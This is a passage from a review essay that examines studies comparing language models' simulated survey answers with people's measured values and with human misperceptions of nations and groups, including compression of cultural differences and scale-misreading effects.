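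To check whether language could explain the pattern, the researchers surveyed another 4,666 people in nine countries where English is not the main language, using translations into languages such as Arabic, Spanish and Urdu, and prompted the models in the same languages. The estimates for non-Western countries were still too low. They also used a questionnaire based on a different theory, Morality-as-Cooperation, which divides morality into seven ways of cooperating, including loyalty to family, returning favours and bravery. With data from 63 countries in 29 languages, they again found large errors for non-Western countries. The result therefore doesn't depend on English prompts or on one list of values. However, both questionnaires use rating scales, so differences in how people use them could affect both sets of results.

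### What the word "stereotyping" rests on

Neither the abstract nor Dolan's account mentions human guesses about these countries. The abstract describes the models as stereotyping because their estimates are wrong in predictable ways.

Atari told Dolan that American liberals and conservatives misread each other's values in predictable ways, and that the team wanted to know whether AI makes the same kinds of errors. Jesse Graham, another researcher on the team, led the 2012 study of these misjudgments, which collected both people's own answers and their predictions of others' answers. Atari also says that AI systems can reproduce people's existing distorted views of other groups. Testing this for nations would require comparing the models' estimates with people's predictions.

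The researchers had in mind a specific human error that psychologists call *valence inaccuracy*, in which people overestimate good qualities in groups like their own and underestimate them in other groups. The models' overall pattern looks like this error if we treat the West as their own group. But people in Morocco who made the same error would presumably overrate Moroccans and underrate Americans. At most, then, the models share an error with Western guessers, and a study would need to recruit guessers from several regions to find out whether they do.

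The errors on particular values fit popular images of these countries less well. The models underestimated how much people in non-Western societies care about purity, whereas someone who pictured those societies as devout and traditional would probably overestimate it. They also overestimated Westerners' concern for authority, which someone who pictured Westerners as individualists with little respect for authority would underestimate. Nobody has measured how common these images are among people asked about the 48 countries, so the mismatch is only a reason to doubt that the models repeat people's stereotypes.

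Compression could also produce the overall pattern. If average moral concern were 3.2 in the United States and 4.2 in Nigeria, a model that halved the gap would estimate 3.45 and 3.95. It would overestimate Americans by 0.25 and underestimate Nigerians by the same amount, but still correctly rank Nigerians higher. A model that reproduced a stereotype of Westerners as more moral would rank Americans higher. The errors have the same signs in both cases, so only the models' ranking of the countries could distinguish the two explanations. Compression explains the pattern only if the non-Western countries really do have higher averages, and those higher averages could partly reflect a habit of agreeing with statements on questionnaires.

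### Everyday norms in 90 societies

Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) measured compression directly in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*. They tested newer models on smaller matters, such as whether it is appropriate to argue at a party or kiss in a public park. The measured preferences came from the Global Study of Everyday Norms, in which 25,422 people in 90 societies rated 150 scenarios, each combining one of 15 behaviours with one of 10 situations. Ratings run from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to 2.5 (extremely appropriate).

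The researchers asked four models to estimate the average rating that people in each society would give, and repeated every question five times. They measured error in the size of the differences between societies by dividing the standard deviation of a model's estimates for a scenario by the standard deviation of the real averages. A ratio below 1 means compression. They measured error in the pattern of differences by correlating the estimates with the real averages across societies. A model that halved every difference would have a ratio of 0.5 but still have a correlation of 1.

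| Model | Spread between societies, relative to survey | Correlation across societies | Correlation across scenarios within a society |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.87 |

All four models underestimated the differences between societies by more than half, and their estimates only weakly matched the pattern of those differences. Noise in the survey explains little of this, since perfect estimates would have had a correlation of about 0.90 with the survey averages. After correction for noise in both the survey and the models' answers, the correlations across societies rose only to between 0.26 and 0.40, and the ratios of estimated to actual spread were between 0.47 and 0.54.

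The last column shows that the models predicted fairly well which of the 150 scenarios people within a society found more acceptable. The models' ratings across scenarios were also spread more widely than people's, by 33% to 58% on average. The compression is therefore specific to differences between societies and doesn't come from a general tendency to give middling answers.

The models did much better on some behaviours than on others. For GPT-5, the average correlation across societies was 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. All four models did better on behaviours that people object to as vulgar. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that writers may discuss cultural differences about vulgarity more openly, although they caution that the study covered only 15 behaviours. Another possible explanation is that the models repeat popular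 beliefs. Many people have firm ideas about where couples can kiss in public, and those ideas may be largely right, but few have any idea where it is rude to read a newspaper.

Respondents were mostly students, with an average age of 28, so the models might have been describing a different population. To check, the researchers asked GPT-5 specifically about university students and compared its estimates with the students' own averages. The correlation across societies was 0.30, barely higher than the 0.28 for the general prompt. The survey's national averages on belief in God and two other measures also corresponded well with those from representative surveys.

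Prompts in local languages helped somewhat. In a test with 16 societies and 30 scenarios, they raised the correlations by 0.04 to 0.12 and restored 22% to 69% of the missing variation. Asking about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in each country's own language also increased the differences between countries, but brought them closer to the real ones in only two of the four models. Algeria and Saudi Arabia allowed a cleaner comparison, because people in both had answered the same Arabic questionnaire. No model reproduced the real differences between them, whether the prompts were in English or Arabic.

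Eriksson and colleagues also left out the country label to find the models' default answers. For three of the four models, the default was closest to the same model's estimates for the United States. For Claude Opus 4.6, it was closest to the estimates for Australia, with the United States second. But the defaults were not especially close to Americans' real answers. Among the 90 real national averages, the American one ranked between 4th and 24th in closeness, depending on the model. According to IT Brief Australia, Atari and colleagues had earlier given ChatGPT the World Values Survey and found its answers closest to those of Germany, Britain, Australia and New Zealand. A researcher who finds such a match should still check the particular questions being studied.

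### Do the two studies disagree?

The studies mostly measured different things. Zewail and colleagues calculated how far the models' answers were from each country's average answers, and found larger errors outside the West. Eriksson and colleagues focused on differences between societies. When they looked at errors within societies, they also found smaller errors in more developed societies, with correlations between development and error of −0.52 to −0.77 across 85 societies.

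But most of that link disappeared when they accounted for two features of the survey answers. In more developed societies, norms tended to be closer to the world average and ratings tended to vary more from one scenario to another, and both features went with smaller errors. Development and the variation in ratings are closely related, so the data cannot fully separate their effects. Still, a model could look better informed about the West simply because Western answers are easier to predict.

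A further analysis supports that possibility. The researchers measured how much of each society's departure from the world average the models reproduced, with a slope of 1 meaning full reproduction. The average slopes were between 0.18 and 0.29 for Western societies and between 0.26 and 0.44 for Asian ones. The models were poor at capturing what is distinctive about either group, and they did no better for Western societies than for Asian ones.

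The errors also differ in direction. On average, the models in the study of everyday norms rated behaviour as less acceptable than people did, by 0.19 to 0.64 points, which made people seem too strict. The older models in Zewail and colleagues' study made non-Western people seem too little concerned with morality. These results are compatible, because someone can care deeply about fairness and not mind a stranger singing. But they make it hard to summarise the models' errors as a single view of non-Western people.

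Neither result closely resembles the beliefs about national character that Terracciano and colleagues measured. Those beliefs greatly exaggerated the differences between cultures, whereas the models in the study of everyday norms understated them. A model could still have learned its ranking of countries from popular belief while understating the differences between them. The correlations across societies are weak enough to allow many such mistakes.

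### High correlations that say little about countries

In other evaluations, models seem to estimate national values well. *EvalMORAAL* (Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri, 2025) tested 20 models on moral questions from two international surveys. The main prompt was to recall a country's norms on a topic such as divorce, reason about them, and give a score from −1 to 1. Scores from Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o correlated at 0.90 and 0.89 with the World Values Survey, which covered 55 countries and 19 topics. Across all models, the average correlation was 0.82 for Western regions but only 0.61 for non-Western ones. The weakest results were for sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia and the Middle East.

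Even the highest of these figures partly reflects which acts people condemn almost everywhere, rather than differences between countries, because it pools all 1,045 combinations of country and topic. In the study of everyday norms, the models with correlations above 0.8 within societies had correlations of about 0.3 or less across them.

The regional gap is also hard to interpret because a correlation tends to be lower where the real answers vary less, even if the model's errors are no larger. Mohammadi and colleagues also counted "don't know" answers and refusals as zero, the middle of the scale, which would distort the averages most in countries where many people declined to answer. They compared the models only with measured preferences.

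Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, avoided pooling by comparing the distances between countries. They gave GPT-4o-mini moral questions from the World Values Survey and the European Values Study in the languages of the original interviews, without naming a country. For countries with several survey languages, they weighted the model's answers in each language by the number of people who had used it. They then calculated how far apart each pair of countries was in people's answers and in the model's.

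The model's answers brought WEIRD and non-WEIRD countries closer together. Distances within each group stayed about the same or grew slightly, except between countries that share a language. Those countries get the same answers by design, because the prompts distinguish countries only by language. The overall pattern differs from ordinary compression, which would shrink all the distances.

The result also depended on the topic. The model condemned tax cheating, bribery and similar acts almost equally in every language, and more strongly than people did. On personal matters such as abortion and divorce, its answers clustered around values typical of WEIRD countries. On political violence, its answers varied more between countries than people's did. Vicario and colleagues interpret the overall pattern as moral convergence. They named no countries and collected no lay predictions, so they measured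 how the model's default answers change with language. This may have little to do with how it would answer questions about Moroccans or Swedes.

### Driverless cars and national preferences

Dilemmas about driverless cars avoid some of the problems with rating scales, because each answer is a choice of which of two groups to spare. Researchers summarise the choices with the *average marginal component effect*, which is how much a feature, such as being young, changes a group's chance of being spared when the other features vary at random. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* compares models with people on nine preferences, including sparing more lives over fewer, pedestrians over passengers, and people crossing legally over those crossing illegally.

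Studies have adapted the method to test cultural differences. *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025) gives models personas based on seven characteristics, including culture. It cites earlier work by Takemoto, who found that models' choices differed from human participants' choices by an amount that varied by model. *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024) instead varies the language of the prompt, and hypothesizes that a model will share the preferences of people who speak that language. Even if it does, the result could reflect language rather than nationality, since a prompt in Spanish does not distinguish Mexico from Spain.

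*Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024) also uses many languages and takes its human data from the original experiment. Although that experiment collected 40 million decisions, only 130 of its 233 countries and territories had more than 100 participants, so for many places the human average is too uncertain to show whether a model is wrong. This work compares models with people's own choices, not with outsiders' guesses about those choices.

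### Personal advice and the case of Japan

The result that most resembles an old national stereotype comes from a study of personal advice, *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026). Jeripity Venkata gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten dilemmas on topics such as arranged marriage, care for parents and disagreement with a manager. The prompts varied in language and in whether the user named one of ten countries as home. Two other models scored the 840 answers from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist), and Jeripity Venkata compared the scores with national averages from the World Values Survey, converted to the same scale.

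On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey answers. The gap was largest for Nigeria, at 1.85 points, and was 0.82 for India. Advice about marriage and women's careers leaned furthest towards individualism, while advice about challenging a manager was slightly more deferential than the survey answers. Japan was the only country for which the advice was more collectivist than the survey answers on average, by 0.43 points. All three models erred in this direction, although Japan's survey answers scored 4.07 for individualism, above the 3.52 for the United States. Jeripity Venkata suspects that the models learned a traditional picture of Japan as hierarchical and group-minded.

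Projection could produce part of this result. A model that gave everyone advice with a score of 3.5 would be too individualist for Nigeria (survey score 1.94) and too collectivist for Japan, without drawing on any assumptions about either country. Projection can't be the whole explanation, because India has nearly the same survey score as Nigeria (2.08) but a much smaller gap. The models evidently adapted their advice to some countries. A direct test for Japan would compare a model's advice on the same dilemma to a Japanese user and to a user who names no country. If naming Japan made the advice more collectivist, projection alone could not explain the reversal.

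The survey standard is also questionable, because the study uses attitudes to divorce, for example, to judge advice about arranged marriage. Japan's high score comes largely from its acceptance of divorce and its low religiosity, but people in a secular country can still expect each other to put their family or company first. Jeripity Venkata argues that agreement among the three models rules out a quirk of one model, but an unsuitable standard would affect the results for all three. Advice also differs from simulation, since a model could predict exactly what most Japanese people believe and still advise one of them to do something else.

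Some indirect evidence suggests that a model's picture of a country might be out of date. Eriksson and colleagues asked their four models to estimate norms for the present and for twenty years earlier, then compared the estimated changes with the changes between two surveys of 26 societies. The estimates from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 appeared to reflect some of the real change, but only because of questions about listening to music on headphones. Without those questions, the correlation between real and estimated change was close to zero for both, slightly negative for GPT-5.4, and 0.35 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Models that track change this poorly could easily retain an old picture of a country, but this doesn't establish that they have done so for Japan. It is also unknown whether people today would make the same mistake. Researchers could find out by asking laypeople to predict Japanese answers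 to the five survey questions used as the standard.

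## Studies that compare model errors with human misperceptions

A few studies have asked people what others think or choose and compared their answers with a model's output. Most concern American political parties and demographic groups. The one study that collected predictions from people in many countries asked them about their own compatriots, not about foreigners.

### Making an error and predicting it

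Suppose that 69% of people would give up part of their income to fight climate change, but most people believe that only 43% would. If a researcher asks a model what percentage would pay and it answers 43%, the model makes the same error people do. If the researcher asks what percentage people *think* would pay, 43% is the right answer, and the model can predict this mistaken belief without sharing it.

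Powdthavee and Geiger (2026), in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, tested whether models can predict how much people underestimate their compatriots' support for climate action. The human data came from 129,902 people in 125 countries, who said whether they would contribute 1% of their household income every month and estimated how many others in their country would. Worldwide, 69% were willing to contribute, but people estimated that only 43% were. The average gap across countries was 28.7 percentage points.

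The researchers asked four models to estimate what people in each country believed. The most detailed prompt included facts such as average age, income and temperature, as well as the share of people who were actually willing. For Argentina, it included the fact that 62.2% were willing to give 1% of their income, and a reminder to estimate beliefs about willingness instead of willingness itself.

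| Model | Average gap with full prompt (real gap 28.7) | Correlation with real gaps | Error with country name only | Error with name and actual willingness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 27.3 | 0.77 | 7.6 | 5.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 24.0 | 0.67 | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 15.4 | 0.60 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.2 | 0.15 | 13.0 | 14.9 |

The errors are average distances, in percentage points, between the model's estimate and what people in a country believed.

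The correlation of 0.77 overstates how well Claude estimated people's beliefs. The gap is actual willingness minus believed willingness, and the prompt supplied the actual figure. A model that answered 40% for every country would still produce wider gaps where actual willingness was higher. If the real gaps also widen with actual willingness, the two sets would correlate even though the model knew nothing about any country's beliefs.

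The error in the estimated beliefs is a fairer measure. With the full prompt, Claude's estimates were off by 4.6 points on average in the countries set aside for testing, compared with 4.8 for an ordinary regression with similar inputs. However, the regression was fitted to people's beliefs in other countries, while Claude's prompt contained no such examples. Given only a country's name, three of the four models came within 10 points on average, which suggests that they contained some information about the human error.

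Information about actual willingness made Claude and Llama more accurate but made GPT-4o mini and Gemini less accurate, because the latter two gave it too much weight. In effect, they overestimated how well informed people are about their compatriots.

The models might also have seen the survey's results, which appeared in early 2024, before the stated end of the training data for Claude, Llama and Gemini. Powdthavee and Geiger doubt that memorization explains the predictions, partly because Gemini had the most recent training data and did worst. GPT-4o mini's performance supports their view, since its training data ended in October 2023 and it did almost as well as Claude when given only country names.

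Every prompt asked about people's beliefs, so these results show that the models can describe a human error. To test whether the models also make it, a researcher could ask them how many people in each country are willing to pay, without giving the answer. Estimates that were too low in most countries would suggest a shared error. That error would still not be a national stereotype, since people in very different countries underestimated their compatriots' willingness to pay in the same way.

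### Choices between gambles

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, came closer to testing whether models make a human error. They gave models 9,831 problems, each a choice between two gambles that at least 15 people had already made. In one version, the models predicted what a person would choose, and in another they chose as if they were that person. The "rational" option in this study is the gamble with the higher average payout.

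| | Correlation with people's choices | Correlation with the higher average payout |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| People | – | 0.48 |

The table shows the models' predictions when the prompt told them to reason step by step. GPT-4o predicted that people would almost always take the option with the higher average payout, but people often did not. The choices it made for itself were nearly as rational, with a correlation of 0.90. When Liu and colleagues asked it to predict the choices of monkeys instead, its answers became less rational and closer to what people had chosen.

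Much of this rationality depended on the reasoning step. Without it, GPT-4 Turbo's predictions correlated at only 0.41 with the higher average payout, and they matched people's choices about as well as they did with it. Liu and colleagues found that the model sometimes seemed to ignore the probabilities.

Nobody predicted other people's choices in these gambles, so the experiment compares models only with people's measured preferences. Liu and colleagues cite Faro and Rottenstreich, who found that people expect others to be closer to risk-neutral than they really are. People therefore probably err in the same direction as the models, but by an unknown amount. *Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity* (2025) overstates the evidence when it cites Liu and colleagues as finding that models match people's expectations of others better than people's behaviour, because the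 study did not measure those expectations for the gambles.

A second experiment did include people's beliefs about others. In earlier research by Jern and colleagues, people had ranked 47 of another person's choices by how strongly each suggested that the person liked a particular item. Someone who takes one candy over two others combined, for instance, seems to like it more than someone who takes the only candy on offer. Liu and colleagues had the models compare the same choices in pairs and turned the results into rankings.

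GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with people's. When the items were electric shocks instead of candies, the correlation was 0.87, higher than the model's correlation with either of the main rational theories. The models and people drew similar conclusions from other people's behaviour, but the experiment did not measure what the choosers really liked, so it cannot show whether the models and people shared an error.

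A model that predicts rational choices for everyone can also seem to hold a national stereotype. If it gave everyone a risk-neutral score on Hsee and Weber's index, it would be nearly right about the Shanghai students but would overestimate the Chicago students' boldness, as the real students did. A researcher who looked only at the American figure could mistake this general prediction for a stereotype that Americans are bold. Models may not predict risk neutrality in every task, since GPT-4o was very cautious in the study of lottery choices in four cities.

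### Party positions and representativeness

*Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (Jeoung, Ge and colleagues, 2025) uses ten questions from the American National Election Studies, on subjects such as health insurance and defence spending. It compares where Democrats and Republicans placed themselves, where respondents placed the two parties, and where six language models placed the parties. All three used the same scale for each question, usually from 1 to 7.

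The researchers wanted to know whether models rely on *representativeness*, which is how much more common a trait is in one group than in another:

*R* = *P*(trait | group) / *P*(trait | comparison group)

For example, about 10% of people of Irish descent have red hair, compared with less than 2% of people worldwide, so *R* is more than 5. Someone who judges by representativeness will therefore overestimate how many people of Irish descent have red hair. The resulting stereotype contains a "kernel of truth" because it exaggerates a real difference.

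Jeoung and colleagues measured this exaggeration with a number *γ*. In the notation used earlier for measured preferences (*M*) and lay predictions (*P*), their formula for Republicans is:

*P*(Republicans) = *M*(Republicans) + *γ* × [*M*(Republicans) − *M*(Democrats)]

*γ* is 0 if people place Republicans correctly and 1 if they place them twice as far from Democrats as they really are. For the models, the simulated answer replaces *P*.

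| | Average *γ* | Placement of Republicans if the true averages were 3.5 for Democrats and 4.5 for Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Human respondents | 0.44 | 4.94 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.59 | 5.09 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.76 | 5.26 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.86 | 5.36 |
| GPT-4 | 0.89 | 5.39 |
| GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro | 1.66 | 6.16 |

On average, all six models erred in the same direction as people, and by more. The prompt asked where the parties stood, not where people thought they stood, so the models were making the human error themselves rather than reporting it. Results varied widely between questions, however. For the human respondents, the standard deviation of *γ* across questions was 1.16, well above its average.

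Some of the apparent exaggeration may be correct. The survey asked respondents to place "the Democratic Party", which may mean its leaders or platform, while the measured preference is the average of its supporters. A party can hold a stronger position than its typical voter. The survey file also combines data from 1948 to 2020. If the parties have moved apart, a model that described them accurately today would seem to exaggerate compared with people who answered decades ago.

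The results on defence spending show how representativeness could produce an error. The most common Republican answer was 4, but the most representative was 6, which was 2.36 times as common among Republicans as among Democrats. The models overestimated the Republican average by up to 2.01 points. On a general scale from liberal to conservative, 6 was both the most common and the most representative Republican answer, and the models overestimated the average by at most 0.89 points. Both results fit the theory, but they cover only two of the ten questions.

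Jeoung and colleagues also tried prompts based on the finding that people can correct this kind of mistake once they notice it. A warning about representativeness usually reduced the stereotyping they measured. That doesn't show that models and people make the mistake for the same reason, because a warning could push a model towards more moderate answers.

The models also exaggerated most differences between the parties on a questionnaire about moral values. The researchers had no human predictions for those questions, so they could compare the models only with what Democrats and Republicans said about themselves.

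### Stereotypes that people do not share

Models can also stereotype groups in ways that people do not, as Zhao and colleagues found with their abstract art and inkblots. Besides the 300 people who gave their own associations, five other groups of 300 each predicted the associations of one pair of groups, either Republicans and Democrats, men and women, extroverts and introverts, city and country people, or morning and night people. The study tested GPT-4o mini and a small Llama model.

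The researchers measured how different the answers for two groups were by having the same two models predict, from the words alone, which group an answer belonged to. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Answers | Correct guesses about the group |
|---|---|
| People's own associations | 46–60% |
| People's predictions for each group | 57–79% |
| The models' predictions for each group | 71–99.9% |

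People's own associations barely differed between groups, but people expected some difference. The models predicted much sharper differences, and the content of their predictions resembled neither the groups' real associations nor an exaggerated version of them. Zhao and colleagues call this "stereotype hallucination". The models' mistakes did not follow people's, so this is not a shared error.

Human participants might have predicted smaller differences between the groups if they had not first read a false statement that research had found significant ones. The models might also have been especially good at recognising their own stereotypes when they guessed which group an answer came from, but this cannot explain the whole result because each model could also easily sort the other's predictions.

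### Answering as a member or as an outsider

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson compared members of American groups, defined by race, gender, age or disability, with outsiders who imitated them. The outsiders' free-text imitations serve as lay predictions. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two small open models.

One question asked what it is like to be a member of the group in American society today, and others asked for political opinions. The researchers compared the texts using six measures, based on wording, meaning and position on a five-point scale. With four models, this gave 24 comparisons for each identity on the question about life in America.

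The models' answers for a White person were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 23 of the 24 comparisons, as were those for a person with impaired vision in 18 and a non-binary person in 16. On the two political questions, the answers were significantly closer to the imitations in 32 of the 48 comparisons for a non-binary person, 27 for a person with impaired vision, 27 for Generation Z, 26 for a woman and 15 for a White person. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned not being able to see pictures of crowds at the border.

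The models gave an outsider's version of these groups' answers when the researchers wanted a member's. The prompts did not ask how outsiders see the groups, so the models were not just predicting a misperception. This happened consistently for only some identities. It did not happen when participants and models judged whether a message was offensive or rewrote text to be more positive, because identity had little effect on those answers.

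The 24 comparisons also reuse the same texts, so they are not independent. The models may resemble the outsiders partly because both were playing a role. When asked about immigration, someone pretending to be blind will probably mention blindness more often than a blind person would. That would make a simulation less realistic, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the model and the outsiders share a false belief about blind people's opinions. A stronger test would also check whether both misjudge those opinions in the same direction.

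*Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (Kang, Moon and colleagues, 2025) uses questions on which a group's members and outsiders are known to disagree about the group. For example, Democrats think Republicans are more willing to undermine democracy for their party's benefit than Republicans say they are, and Republicans misjudge Democrats in the same way. If a model simulated Republicans as Democrats imagine them, this gap would almost disappear from the simulated answers, because the simulated Republicans would describe their own party as Democrats do.

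The gap between Democrats' view of Republicans and Republicans' view of themselves was 0.445 in the human data. Llama 3.1 70B produced a gap of about 0.14 to 0.15 when the prompt gave only a short demographic description, and 0.193 when it gave a long interview-style life story. Qwen2 72B came much closer to the human gap, with 0.32 to 0.36 for short descriptions and 0.381 for interviews. A small gap is consistent with simulated members answering like outsiders, but it could also occur if the model understated every difference.

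Some simulations got the direction of a misperception wrong. People exaggerate how extremely the other party views both sides, but Llama 3.1 70B produced the opposite pattern when it simulated people from short descriptions. Its simulations got the direction right when they used interviews.

In this study, a good simulation has to reproduce people's errors. A simulated Democrat should misjudge Republicans the way real Democrats do, while a simulated Republican should answer as real Republicans do. A mistaken belief about Republicans is therefore accurate when the model simulates a Democrat's guesses, but an error when it simulates a Republican's own answers.

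### National personas

Two studies of how nations are perceived are relevant, although neither collected guesses about what foreigners would choose. In *Exploring Changes in Nation Perception with Nationality-Assigned Personas in LLMs*, Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025) had five models answer as people from 193 countries and asked which nation came to mind for each of 516 adjectives, such as "brutal and sluggish". Whatever nationality they were assigned, the models tended to favour Western European countries, which were grouped with the United States, Canada and Australia.

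They then asked the models questions from two opinion polls. Gallup had asked Americans what they thought of other countries, and the Pew Research Center had asked people elsewhere what they thought of the United States. Each comparison covered ten countries.

| | Rank correlation with the poll | Average error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Americans' views of other countries | 0.76 to 0.88 | 18 to 28 |
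| Other countries' views of the United States | −0.06 to 0.69 | 31 to 38 |

The simulated Americans ranked countries much as real Americans do, but the simulated people from other countries were far too favourable to the United States. In Hungary, 44% of people had a favourable view of the United States, compared with an average of 93% across the five models. Across the ten countries, the real figures ranged from 44% to 93%, while the models' averages ranged only from 81% to 99%.

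These polls record people's attitudes toward other nations, not their predictions about what people there would choose. An American can dislike Russia without misjudging what Russians would choose. Because the study compares simulations with attitudes, it cannot show whether a model shares people's mispredictions. It does show that the same models can reproduce how Americans rank other countries much better than how people in other countries see America.

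Niszczota, Janczak and Misiak (2025), in *Large language models can replicate cross-cultural differences in personality*, had GPT-4 complete a short personality questionnaire as adults from the United States and South Korea. When each simulated group answered in its own language, GPT-4 correctly gave the Koreans lower average scores for extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness. The sizes of the differences were less accurate. The real difference in conscientiousness was 0.56 standard deviations, while the simulated difference was 1.10 when each group used its own language and 0.18 when both answered in English.

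Niszczota and colleagues argue that national stereotypes would not have helped GPT-4 reproduce these differences, because such stereotypes are often inaccurate. That is reasonable as a general point, but a stereotype can still be right about a particular pair of countries. The lower conscientiousness score for Koreans is more informative, because someone who thinks of Koreans as especially hard-working would predict the opposite. On that trait, GPT-4 may have followed the published measurements instead of popular belief. Confirming this would require people's predictions, which the researchers did not collect.

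### How far the American results apply to nations

People choose a party partly because of their opinions, so supporters of different parties really do disagree. Laypeople usually know which party leans which way, and their main error is to exaggerate the difference. When they compare nations, they can get the order itself wrong, as the students in Chicago and Shanghai did, and beliefs about national character have almost no relation to measured personality. A model that enlarged every real difference would seem to share people's error about parties, yet it would still rank Chicago and Shanghai correctly. The results on party positions are therefore weak evidence of what a model does when people have the direction of a difference wrong.

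Comparing members with outsiders avoids this limitation, because it doesn't require outsiders to be right about the direction of a difference. But the outsiders all lived in the United States. Indians may imagine Japanese people differently from how Americans do, so a model could resemble one group's imitations and not the other's. The results also varied between identities within one country, so a researcher would have to test nationalities separately.

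Even within the United States, studies disagree about how strongly group labels affect a model's answers. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, political views explained about 10% of the real variation in Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% of the simulated variation. By contrast, *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), which used data from the Pew Research Center, found that replacing a simulated person's entire demographic identity changed the model's answers by less than 2% of their error and did not reliably bring them closer to the group's real views. The effect of a party or racial label is therefore a poor predictor of the effect of a country label, which was large in Chuyao Wang's study of 30 European countries.

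The subject of the question may matter as much as the kind of group. People write a great deal about party politics, and on those questions the models erred in the same direction as people. Little has been written about how Republicans or morning people see inkblots, and there the models invented differences of their own. If nations follow the same pattern, models are most likely to share people's errors where the stereotype has often been written down, as with American boldness. On less discussed subjects, a model may make errors about a country that no group of people shares.

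## Why naming a country changes a model's answers

Naming a country could change a model's simulated answer because the model has learned survey results for that country, because it has learned what people say about the place, or for an unrelated reason, such as how it interprets the answer scale. Wang's experiment with the European Social Survey is the most useful for telling these explanations apart because Wang changed one part of the prompt at a time.

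### Adding facts to a prompt

Wang randomly selected 685 real respondents from each of 30 countries and turned 20 facts about each person into a short paragraph. One paragraph describes a married 52-year-old woman in a big German city, including her education, work and income. Wang gave the models each paragraph with one of 42 survey questions, on subjects such as trust in the police, immigration and happiness, and asked for a single number in reply. The study tested Qwen 2.5-7B and Meta's Llama 3.1-8B, and collected about 34.6 million answers across all versions of the experiment.

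Wang added or removed facts in groups to find out which ones mattered. Wang then correlated the simulated country averages for each question with the real ones.

| Facts in the prompt | Median correlation with real country averages (Qwen) |
|---|---|
| Gender, age and year of birth | −0.03 |
| Gender, age, year of birth and country | 0.52 |
| Country only | 0.52 |
| All 20 facts | 0.44 |
| All facts except country and region | 0.34 |

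Almost all of the gain came from naming the country. No other group of facts consistently improved the match, and some made it worse. When Wang added education, work and income to the short profile, the correlations fell slightly, and household income seemed to account for most of the drop.

The last row is fairly high because the remaining facts give clues to the country. Wang trained a simple classifier to guess the country from profiles that didn't name it, and it was right 28.7% of the time, compared with 3.3% for always guessing the same country. It relied on details such as the mix of school qualifications, which varies by country.

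Naming the country did not improve the model's match with individuals, which stayed near zero and well below that of a simple regression. When Wang repeated a run, 95% of the variation in the model's answers within countries was random. So when two simulated Germans with very different lives gave different answers, the difference was mostly due to chance.

Qwen also overestimated the average answer in all 30 countries, by 0.36 scale points in Finland and 1.40 in Bulgaria. With every scale converted to run from 0 to 1, the model's typical error was 0.180, compared with 0.056 when the average of a country's neighbours was used as the estimate. The neighbours' averages had a much smaller advantage in ranking countries. Their median correlation was 0.55, compared with 0.52 when the model was given only the country's name, and that difference is within the variation between identical runs.

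### When a misread scale looks like a stereotype

Qwen ranked the countries backwards on 11 of the 42 questions. Its worst correlation was −0.82, on whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. On trust in the police, the correlation was 0.82. Anyone who saw only the result on gay men and lesbians might conclude that the model was badly wrong about which European countries are tolerant.

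A simpler possible explanation is that the model reversed the scale. On that question low numbers mean agreement, so tolerant countries have low averages. Wang's main prompt gave the range of numbers but not what the ends meant. If a model correctly predicts that Dutch people are especially accepting but treats 5 as the most accepting answer, it will give them high numbers, which mean the opposite on the survey's scale.

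Ten of the 11 questions with backward rankings were among the 13 that Wang had classed as reversed before seeing any results. The eleventh asked whether European unification should go further, where the direction of the numbers is only a convention. Direction alone accounted for 66% of the variation between questions in how well the model ranked countries.

Wang then tested this explanation on 22 questions, with and without the country's name, and with and without word labels at the ends of the scale. When the scale had only numbers, naming the country improved the ranking on ordinary questions and worsened it on reversed ones. When the scale had labels, naming the country improved the ranking on every ordinary question and on eight of the ten reversed questions in the main comparison. With the full profile, the median correlation across the 22 questions was 0.65 with labels and 0.32 in a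 run without them.

Llama showed the same pattern. The effect shrank but did not disappear when Wang dropped the two questions whose results had changed most. Since the model, the respondents and the questions stayed the same, the missing labels must have caused most of the backward rankings.

Hsee and Weber's students also got the ranking backward when they predicted that Americans would take more risks than Chinese people. If a researcher asked a model to simulate Americans and Chinese people rating their willingness to take risks on an unlabelled scale, the model could reproduce the students' mistake just by misreading the scale.

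The scale problem also weakens Wang's suggestion that the model recovers what people say publicly about a country better than what residents report about themselves. In support, Wang notes that the model did well on trust in police, parliament and the courts, which people discuss a great deal, and badly on some questions about health, income and safety after dark. But the questions in this second group that came out backwards all had reversed scales, so the model might have done badly on them however much people had written about the subject. Comparing topics only on questions with labelled scales would be a fairer test.

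### Giving respondents the wrong country

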